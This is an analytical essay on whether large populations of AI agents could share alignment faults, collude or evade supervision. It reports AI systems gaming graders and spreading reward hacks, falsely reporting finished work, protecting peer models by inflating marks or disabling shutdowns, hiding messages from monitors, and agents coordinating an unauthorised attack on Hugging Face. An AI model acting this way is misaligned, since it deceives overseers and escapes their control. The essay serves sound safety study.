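Thinking about what the grader wants might be especially likely to spread because it can help with any task, whereas a trick for one computer game is useful only in that game. If a developer divides a million training attempts evenly among ten games, the model can practise each game's trick up to 100,000 times. With 10,000 games, it can practise each trick at most 100 times, but it can still practise working out what the grader wants in all million attempts.

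*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

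Developers can usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by varying its training. If a model was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right because the coin happened to be there, moving the coin around will correct it. This doesn't work on a model that is trying to please whoever awards the points.

However, sincerely trying to do what the developer wants also works across every task, so variety should favour it over narrow tricks just as strongly. Whether reward-seeking or sincerity becomes more common therefore depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing. Suppose that graders are right on 980 tasks out of 1,000, and that a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what they will reward on every task. It succeeds on all 1,000, while a sincere model succeeds on 980. Under the proportional rule used above, that advantage would make reward-seeking about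 7.5 times more common relative to sincerity after 100 rounds. With perfect graders it would have no advantage, and it might do slightly worse, since a model can waste effort guessing what a grader will reward, or guess wrongly. Better graders should therefore help a great deal. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a case of bad grading, in which models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

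In October 2026, METR reviewed how far such problems had affected real products. Anthropic had maintained that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also considered Anthropic's evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment. If METR is right, several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that developers have learned to align AI, and the main source of safety so far will disappear as models reach human level.

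### How alike the AIs would be

A fault in one model matters more if that model and others like it make up most of the AI population. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the AIs in a takeoff would probably be much alike, including in how well aligned they were. He reasoned that most organisations would adapt an existing model, because training one costs so much more than copying it. Some, such as a government that distrusted foreign AI, would insist on their own, but they would probably follow a method that had already worked because a failed training run would be so expensive. Smaller and more reckless developers could afford to match the first human-level AI only after the leaders had moved well beyond it.

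Hubinger also expected AIs to remain alike over time, because developers would use each generation to help build the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports an experiment on how a trait can pass down a line of models without anyone intending it. The original model had learned a fondness for owls from text about owls. The researchers trained the next model only on numbers, and repeated this for ten generations in three separate lines. In the first generation, 56% of answers to a set of test prompts still expressed the trait. By the tenth, 21% did, compared with none of 300 answers from a model that had never had the training. A measure of the models' internal activity faded more slowly than their answers did. The trait was harmless and mostly disappeared, but people could not have found it by searching the later training data for owls, because that data contained only numbers.

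The main objection to Hubinger is that models built in the same way could still differ in alignment, because companies train them further on different material for different jobs. Hubinger thought this further training would mostly tell a sufficiently general model which task to do, without changing its deeper aims. Later evidence is mixed. Evans and colleagues changed a model's whole character by training it on a narrow set of programming examples, which supports the objection. But OpenAI made a model harder to corrupt afterwards by training it in beneficial traits, which suggests that a developer could settle a model's character before customers adapt it.

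Hubinger also feared that similarity among AIs would deprive people of warnings. If every AI had the same hidden aims, all of them could wait for the best moment, and none would have to act early for fear that another would act first. Even if AIs could coordinate in this way, an AI can be deceptive without being good at it, and developers can catch clumsy deception however similar the AIs are. Anthropic got such a warning when it discovered that its model had disguised a stolen answer.

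In late 2026, the market is somewhere between one model and many, and the leading companies use different alignment methods. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that explains its values, while OpenAI relies more on rewarding traits it can measure. But the companies use similar reinforcement learning, and models from more than one of them have shown signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

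*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both papers studied wrong answers rather than wrong aims, and two models that make the same mistakes could still have different aims. But the papers do show that buying AI from several companies provides less variety than the number of companies suggests.

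### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose four models each supply a quarter of the AI population, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious alignment fault. The chance that none has such a fault is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so there is an 18.5% chance that at least a quarter of all AIs have a serious fault.

By contrast, if a million people each had an independent 5% chance of being seriously untrustworthy, the number who were would almost certainly be close to 50,000. The chance that a quarter of them were untrustworthy would be almost nil, and even among 100 people it would be less than one in a billion. Armies and banks depend on this. They expect some staff to be disloyal or dishonest and organize work so that the rest can stop them.

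Faults in the four models are unlikely to be fully independent, because their developers use similar training methods. Suppose the shared method has a 4% chance of giving every model the fault, and that if it doesn't, each model has an independent chance of about 1%. Each model then still has a 5% chance overall. The table compares this case with other populations. In every row, 5% of AIs are faulty on average.

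| AI population | At least a quarter faulty | At least half faulty | All faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four models, independent | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Four models, shared method | 7.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| A million separately trained models, independent | Almost nil | Almost nil | Almost nil |
| A million separately trained models, shared method | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

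The shared method makes it less likely that a quarter of the population is faulty, because the faults tend to occur together or not at all. But it raises the chance that every AI is faulty from about one in 160,000 to one in 25. Which change matters more depends on how many faulty AIs it would take to cause a disaster. If a quarter were enough, four independent models would be the most dangerous population in the table, more dangerous than a single model. If people could rely on the sound AIs to restrain the faulty ones, the chance that every AI is faulty would matter most.

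Training many more models separately would help only if their failures had different causes. A million models that share a method would still have a 4% chance of all being faulty. The percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but other small numbers would give a similar comparison. Faults can also become correlated after training, for instance when agents learn to cheat from one another.

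### One repair for every copy

Copying spreads repairs as well as faults, since one retrained model can replace every copy. If a fault comes from a training method that several companies use, the same fix could work for all of them, provided they tell one another about it. The work on how training selects traits is an encouraging example of such cooperation, since researchers from rival companies wrote it together.

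A large population also makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million decisions. A company that tests 100,000 decisions before release has a 99% chance of missing the fault. If 100 million agents then each make 100 decisions a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times on the first day. If somebody is watching and each occurrence does limited harm, the company will soon have enough examples to study the fault.

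But repairs don't always reach every copy. The developer of a downloadable model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro can't change the copies that people already have. A company that runs its own model can replace it centrally, but its customers may depend on the model by then, and switching it off during the repair could stop hospitals and banks from working. A variety of models would help, because customers could use a different company's model in the meantime.

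Above all, the company has to find the fault while it can still act. It is likely to do so if the fault appears at random, because a few copies will fail while the rest keep working. A fault with a common trigger would give no such warning. For example, a bug that depends on a date does nothing until that date, and then it affects every copy. The King Lear problem is similar. If the trigger were a real opportunity to take power, every copy could behave perfectly until the opportunity came, so the company would have no early failure to show it how to fix the fault.

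## Whether many AIs would act together

Karnofsky's scenario requires AIs to cooperate against people, and a shared alignment fault doesn't guarantee that they would. A million copies of a model might all prefer to escape supervision, yet each might do nothing because it couldn't tell when the others would act. But many AIs can do the same harmful thing at once without cooperating.

### Four forms of joint action

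Suppose that a thousand shops let AI agents set their prices. The agents could come to overcharge customers in at least four ways.

| Form | What happens in the shops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct | All the agents run on one model, which has a habit of rounding prices up | A shared cause, such as the same weights |
| Imitation | One agent advertises a false discount and gets away with it, and agents that see this do the same | A view of what other agents do, and a tendency to copy it |
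| Tacit coordination | Each agent learns that its rivals match every price cut, so none of them cuts prices | Repeated dealings, and some ability to predict how others will respond |
| Conspiracy | The agents agree by message to raise prices and hide the agreement from the shops' owners | A common aim, a way to communicate, trust and secrecy |

Each form needs a different remedy. Retraining the model would fix the rounding habit, but it wouldn't help against agents that had learned from experience that price cuts aren't profitable. The forms can also be hard to tell apart, because a thousand identical prices might come from a conspiracy or from a thousand copies of one model doing the same calculation.

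*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AIs by the AIs' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, AIs with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid each other but collide. In conflict, AIs with different goals fail to cooperate, as when agents that manage rival fishing fleets empty a lake of fish. In collusion, AIs cooperate when people don't want them to, whether or not they communicate with each other.

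A revolt would be collusion on an enormous scale, so anything that causes miscoordination or conflict among the AIs would make it harder. Early language models were prone to both. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training. Another team tested 15 models in groups that had to share a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. But developers want agents that work well in teams, and agents could use the same skills to collude.

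### Why copies might cooperate

Human rebels find it hard to start a revolt because each is better off staying at home unless enough others join. Suppose an AI values a successful revolt at 10, continuing its work at 3 and getting caught in a failed revolt at 0. It expects to gain by joining only if it thinks the chance of success is above 30%. It might put that chance at 5% among strangers, but much higher if it knew it was one of a million copies, because it could reason that the others were probably reaching the same decision.

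Hammond and colleagues discuss how near-copies might reason in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who faces a near-copy of itself might expect the copy to choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning, while others object that one player's choice does not cause the other's. Copies also don't always choose alike, because each responds to what is in its own working memory. For example, an instance that has spent a week on a hospital's booking software has different information in its working memory from one that is drafting a lease.

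Copies might also share an aim more fully than people do. Soldiers who believe in their cause usually also want to survive the war, but if every copy wanted people never to alter the model's weights, none would care which copy achieved this or whether that copy survived.

AIs could communicate easily. Karnofsky remarks in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to one another. People could monitor the messages, but AIs might hide their meaning. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model tried to hide a message to another in ordinary text, while an equally capable model looked for anything suspicious. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The models did better when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies of one model would share a great deal of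 knowledge, although an overseer built on the same model would share it too. The researchers had asked the models to hide messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be inclined to do so unprompted.

### Why they might not

Most instances would be working for somebody, so copies with the same weights could still be working against each other. For example, one copy might represent the buyer of a house and another the seller, each with instructions to negotiate against the other. How much this would hinder a revolt depends on where a model's aims come from. If they come mostly from its instructions, the copies will have almost as many aims as they have users. If the model has a lasting aim of its own and follows instructions only while that is useful, all the copies may share that aim.

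Copies of an AI can have conflicting aims even if they express them in the same words. If each copy wants "I get the reward", copy A wants A to get it and copy B wants B to get it. Selfish copies could still cooperate if a takeover would benefit all of them, and since a reward is only a number, whoever controlled the scoring could give every copy the maximum. But most copies would have to trust the few that seized control to keep rewarding them.

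AIs from rival companies might have different aims, and some might gain more from a deal with people than from joining other AIs. People could reward an AI for exposing a plot. If the law let AIs own property, an AI might also become rich by selling its work, without the risk of a revolt. It would then have reason to support courts that protect property, since newer and more capable AIs might otherwise take what it owned. However, people would have less to offer as they lost influence. Once AIs did nearly all the work and enforced most of the laws, they could divide people's share of the wealth among themselves. People would then depend on AIs valuing the existing rules more than the extra wealth.

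The risk of exposure also grows with the number of conspirators. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 AIs, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of telling people about it. The chance that none tells is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But copies of the same model are not independent. If there were instead a 0.1% chance that the model was the kind that reports plots, every copy would behave the same way, and the plot would stay secret 99.9% of the time. Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they share weights but receive different inputs.

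### The balance of power

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that spreading powerful AI among many companies and governments doesn't protect people if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The important comparison is then between the number and resources of all the AIs and those of all the people, regardless of how many owners the AIs have. He does consider competition a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, since each owner can use its own AI to stop anyone else's from doing great harm, and no single actor can bring down civilisation.

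This reply assumes that nearly every company's AIs are misaligned. In the earlier example of four models with a shared training method, all four were faulty in 4% of cases. If only one were faulty, the other three companies would have three times as many AIs to use against it. The reply also assumes that misaligned AIs would side with one another, but their goals may differ as much from each other's as from people's. The essay doesn't argue for either assumption, so the reply shows only that rivalry among owners is no protection once their AIs have joined forces.

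The objection also depends on sound AIs noticing that others were plotting, and then reporting or resisting them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

### Coordinating without an agreement

AIs can act together without communicating. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that set prices from data such as competitors' prices. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 9% at stations that had competitors, and by 28% where there were only two stations. The programs had apparently learned to avoid undercutting one another, which was probably easier to learn with only one rival.

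High prices alone don't prove collusion, even tacit collusion. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million, too high to have helped either seller. Few researchers had tested language models for collusion when Hammond and colleagues wrote.

Christiano describes how AIs could turn against people at the same time without any agreement between them. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking AI systems behave well for as long as that serves them. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, makes a few automated systems fail because conditions no longer resemble those in their training. Their failures cause other systems to fail, and frightened people make matters worse. If a cyberattack stopped payments, for example, automated warehouses might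 halt deliveries, and hospital systems that relied on those deliveries might start to ration drugs.

At some point during the shock, it becomes doubtful that people can recover. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well, because they gain more by securing a strong position for the aftermath. Each can work this out for itself, and the shock gives all of them the same signal. They can therefore act together without secret messages or trust in one another, and there would be no plan for an informer to expose in advance. But the scenario requires that many systems already seek influence and that society depends on them too heavily to manage while they are switched off.

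Automated systems have already amplified shocks on a small scale. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs had no goals that depended on the aftermath, so the crash illustrates how failures spread but not the change in incentives that Christiano fears.

### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

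*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on imitation, with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the design and main tests of each experiment before running it. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

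Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their members' code, with each entry marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

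Some models copied cheats more readily than others. When shown a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, compared with 9% without one, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

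Cheating could still spread after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code was marked as accepted. After three further rounds, cheating reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

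There are two likely explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The effect of the labels supports the first, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Neither involves a conspiracy, since each agent cheated on its own task and gained nothing when others cheated. Agents also cheated about as often when the original cheater recommended its method in the chat (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54 of 84).

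The habit was also fairly easy to interrupt. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. This imitation depends on what agents can currently see, so clearing their memory may be enough to stop it. It could last longer if developers trained later models on the accepted work.

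### Agents that organised themselves

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came much closer to a conspiracy. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them from communicating with each other. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Some agents found a way to leave messages for others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

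The agents soon developed conventions. They asked one another to hold off while they used shared resources, and announced plans so that others could veto them. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, but another had the same idea about five hours later and it caught on. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments. But the system often broke down. Agents disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

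The AIs' common aim was to fool the program that graded their tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how that program worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

These agents cooperated even though they had different tasks. An OpenAI researcher quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) said the agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it.

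The evidence on selfish aims is more mixed. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. That is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. But many of these agents had little computing budget left or expected the grader to disqualify them, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one such experiment decided not to complete its own version because the risk to its task was too great.

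Some agents refused to take part. A few called the attack unethical and left, and others obstructed the transfer of private data. Their resistance did not expose the group before the attack was over. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a day after a security alert. An internal team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of those messages.

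The agents wanted to pass a test, which is a long way from a revolt. In the cases where investigators saw them explain why they tampered with their own records, they meant to deceive the automatic grader, not people. All of them came from one company, and about 95% ran on a single research model. OpenAI believes that training the agents to work in teams gave them the habit of seeking out other agents. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same test. Wijk and colleagues caution that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records, which may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. Still, a large group of AIs formed a common purpose within days, against their developer's wishes. Nobody knows whether AIs from rival companies would do the same, or whether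 any such group would seek power over people.

### Models that protect other models

A balance of power would work only if AIs were willing to act against other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models routine jobs, such as marking another AI's work or clearing a server that held the other AI's weights. If the model did its job properly, the other AI would be shut down, and nobody asked the model to prevent this. The model learned about the other AI only from records of how well the two had worked together.

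All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so even for AIs that had been uncooperative, and more often for good partners, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it did not.

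Google DeepMind had earlier found that models in such tests tried to save themselves largely because their prompts stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the research on models protecting other AIs, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not do this, but that they did not know why the models behaved as they did.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five models, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low mark, and the four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they protected an AI. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, so the results are poor evidence that AIs would band together against people. The behavior is still a problem for using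 AIs to keep other AIs in check, because an AI that won't report a colleague is an unreliable inspector whatever the reason.

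## Supervising the population, and using it for alignment research

### How much reading it would take

The most thorough way to supervise an AI would be for a person to read everything it writes, including its written reasoning before it acts. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, or roughly 114,000 words (150,000 tokens) in eight hours without a break. GPT-5 needs an estimated 0.8 to 8 million tokens to match one person's daily work, so each digital worker would need about 5 to 53 full-time readers. The 19 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could produce in 2025 would have needed about 125 million readers.

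Nobody would pay people to read the full record of an AI's work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, which might earn the engineer $50 to $100. Reading the full record of that job would take the engineer 5 to 53 hours, so doing the job without the AI would be much cheaper.

Employers can supervise AIs as they do human employees, by checking the finished work, which is far shorter than the AIs' thoughts. But this catches only faults that show in the finished work. If an agent repairs a hospital's booking software and also leaves itself a hidden way back in, the software works and the hospital has no reason to complain. Finished work can also be too long or too difficult to check. Anthropic warns that if models write millions of lines of code that people can't follow, it could become very hard to tell whether the models are acting as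 intended.

### Rare faults in a large population

Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once every million days of work, on average. A single agent would do this about once every 2,700 years, but 100 million agents would do it 100 times a day. To bring that down to once a year, the developer would have to make each agent about 36,500 times more reliable.

Testing before release can't establish reliability of this kind. To be 95% confident that an agent does serious harm less than once in a million days, a company would have to examine about three million days of its work and find no serious harm. If five people needed a day to read each day of an agent's work, 1,000 people would need around 60 years. They would also have to recognise any harmful act, and the agents would have to behave in the test as they do in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions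 that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

A hundred unrelated serious acts a day by AIs might be tolerable, since societies of millions of people survive serious crimes every day. But if all the agents run on one model, the acts might not stay unrelated. If a financial panic made the fault a thousand times more likely, there would be 100,000 serious acts on the first day.

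### Sampling, summaries and AI reviewers

Since people can't read everything, they can read a sample, read summaries or have other AIs do the reading.

Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If 1% of agents' reports are false, a person who carefully checks 1,000 of them will find about ten. But suppose each of the 100 million agents uses 0.8 million tokens a day and a million people read full time. The readers would cover about 0.2% of the tokens and come across one of the 100 daily acts about every five days. If each agent used 8 million tokens, they would find one about every seven weeks. Inspectors could improve on this by concentrating on risky actions, such as large payments, but they would have to know in advance which actions are risky. A sample can also miss harm that several agents do in stages. One agent might copy a password into a shared file and another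 might use it a week later, and neither record would look alarming by itself.

Summaries allow each person to supervise many more agents. A reader could get through about 230 one-page summaries in a day, but 100 million agents would still need over 400,000 readers. AIs could then summarise the summaries. If each higher-level page covered 200 pages from the level below, three more rounds would reduce 100 million pages to about a dozen, which one official could read. But each round loses information. If 90% of serious problems survived each of these three rounds, 27% would be missing from the pages the official read.

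That assumes the first summary is honest, but the agent that did the work usually writes it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks 29% of the time. Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to report their work without mentioning obstacles they knew about.

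AI reviewers can read all of the agents' records, so people need to check only what the reviewers flag. OpenAI reports that it monitors the full records of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning, when its own staff use them. At that volume, software must do most of the reading. Suppose 100 million agents commit 100 serious acts a day, and a reviewer catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one harmless day's work in a thousand. The reviewer would produce 99 real alerts a day and about 100,000 false ones. If each alert took a person ten minutes to check, about 2,100 people could handle them all. A large company could afford to employ that many, so AI reviewers could make it practical to supervise a population too large for people to monitor by reading the records themselves.

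The weakness is that reviewers may fail in the same way as the agents they review. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious acts. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both miss only 1%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot all reviewers share, perhaps because they run on the same weights. The table shows how many of the 100 daily acts would get past every reviewer.

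| Reviewers checking each agent | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if half of each reviewer's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

If reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second helps a little and adding a third hardly helps at all. A reviewer from a rival company should share fewer blind spots, but models from different companies also tend to make similar mistakes. The worst case is that the agents and their reviewers all want to escape supervision. A reviewer might then recognise a harmful act and approve it anyway, and adding reviewers would achieve nothing.

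### Putting the AIs to work on alignment

The most hopeful reply is that the AIs could help fix the faults as well as look for them. The argument from numbers depends on nobody correcting shared faults in time, and a large population of capable AIs could supply many researchers to correct them. If OpenAI had been able to assign 1% of its estimated 7 million digital workers to alignment in 2025, it would have had 70,000 researchers, about seven times the entire staff of the leading AI companies. Not every problem can be divided among so many researchers, but different alignment faults are to some extent separate problems. Any fix they found could also go into every copy of the next model.

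Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe how such a programme might run. People first confirm that one generation of AI is not secretly working against them. That generation then helps to develop alignment methods for the next one and to gather evidence that the methods worked. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation takes over the research and does the same for its successor. A slow takeoff suits this plan because each generation would be only a little more capable than the one that had to align it.

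The plan has already worked on a small scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to address ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned on a forum.

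The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed on each of three to five tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, raising a model's honesty score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, so a method that failed to improve the model's score on even one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

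The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and methods developed on small models kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models nearly always behaved better than the originals.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In another comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run,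 while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test a method, see the score and try again, whereas the people had one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, which favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 3 percentage points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. For three of the seven faults, no human method both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AIs have better ideas than alignment researchers, but much stronger evidence that they can search cheaply for methods that work once somebody has built a good test.

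Another experiment came closer to one generation of AI aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples but reproduced much of the measured benefit of Anthropic's full alignment training, raising the model's score on the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the score covered only those ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

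A monitor identified cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its proposal. At the same rate, a million attempts would include about 5,000 efforts to deceive a reviewer. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the true number could be higher if the model has trouble recognising its own kind of cheating. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt.

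### Judging what is worth doing

Researchers also have to decide which problems and methods deserve attention, and no program can score that decision automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

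The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would have agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and almost all the models scored close enough to that for luck to explain their results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

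With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so we can't reliably rank the models from these results. The comparison also favors the human researchers, who could talk to a colleague before settling on a score. Before those discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Still, models have made no clear progress on this test, even though they have improved greatly at programming and mathematics.

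*IdeaTaste* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics that people work on but much worse at turning a topic into a specific approach. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in likelihood of success. Work with those strengths and weaknesses could easily mislead a busy reviewer.

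Anthropic found a similar weakness in biology. According to its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimates how new its ideas are and misjudges which technical details matter. By contrast, the agents that Chen and colleagues tested could score every attempt, and they did as well with their own research directions as with ideas from experienced researchers. So models seem to have good research judgement mainly where they can quickly find out whether a choice was right.

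### Why safety could fall behind capability

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts can disagree. AI is likely to take over the crisp tasks first, because a model can practise them without a human grading its work. Customers can also accept the result without reviewing how the AI produced it, which removes most of the work of supervision.

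Research that makes AI more capable includes many tasks with easily measured results. For example, a company can change its training method, run a benchmark and keep the change if the score goes up. But alignment researchers can't safely give an AI a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the AI they are worried about.

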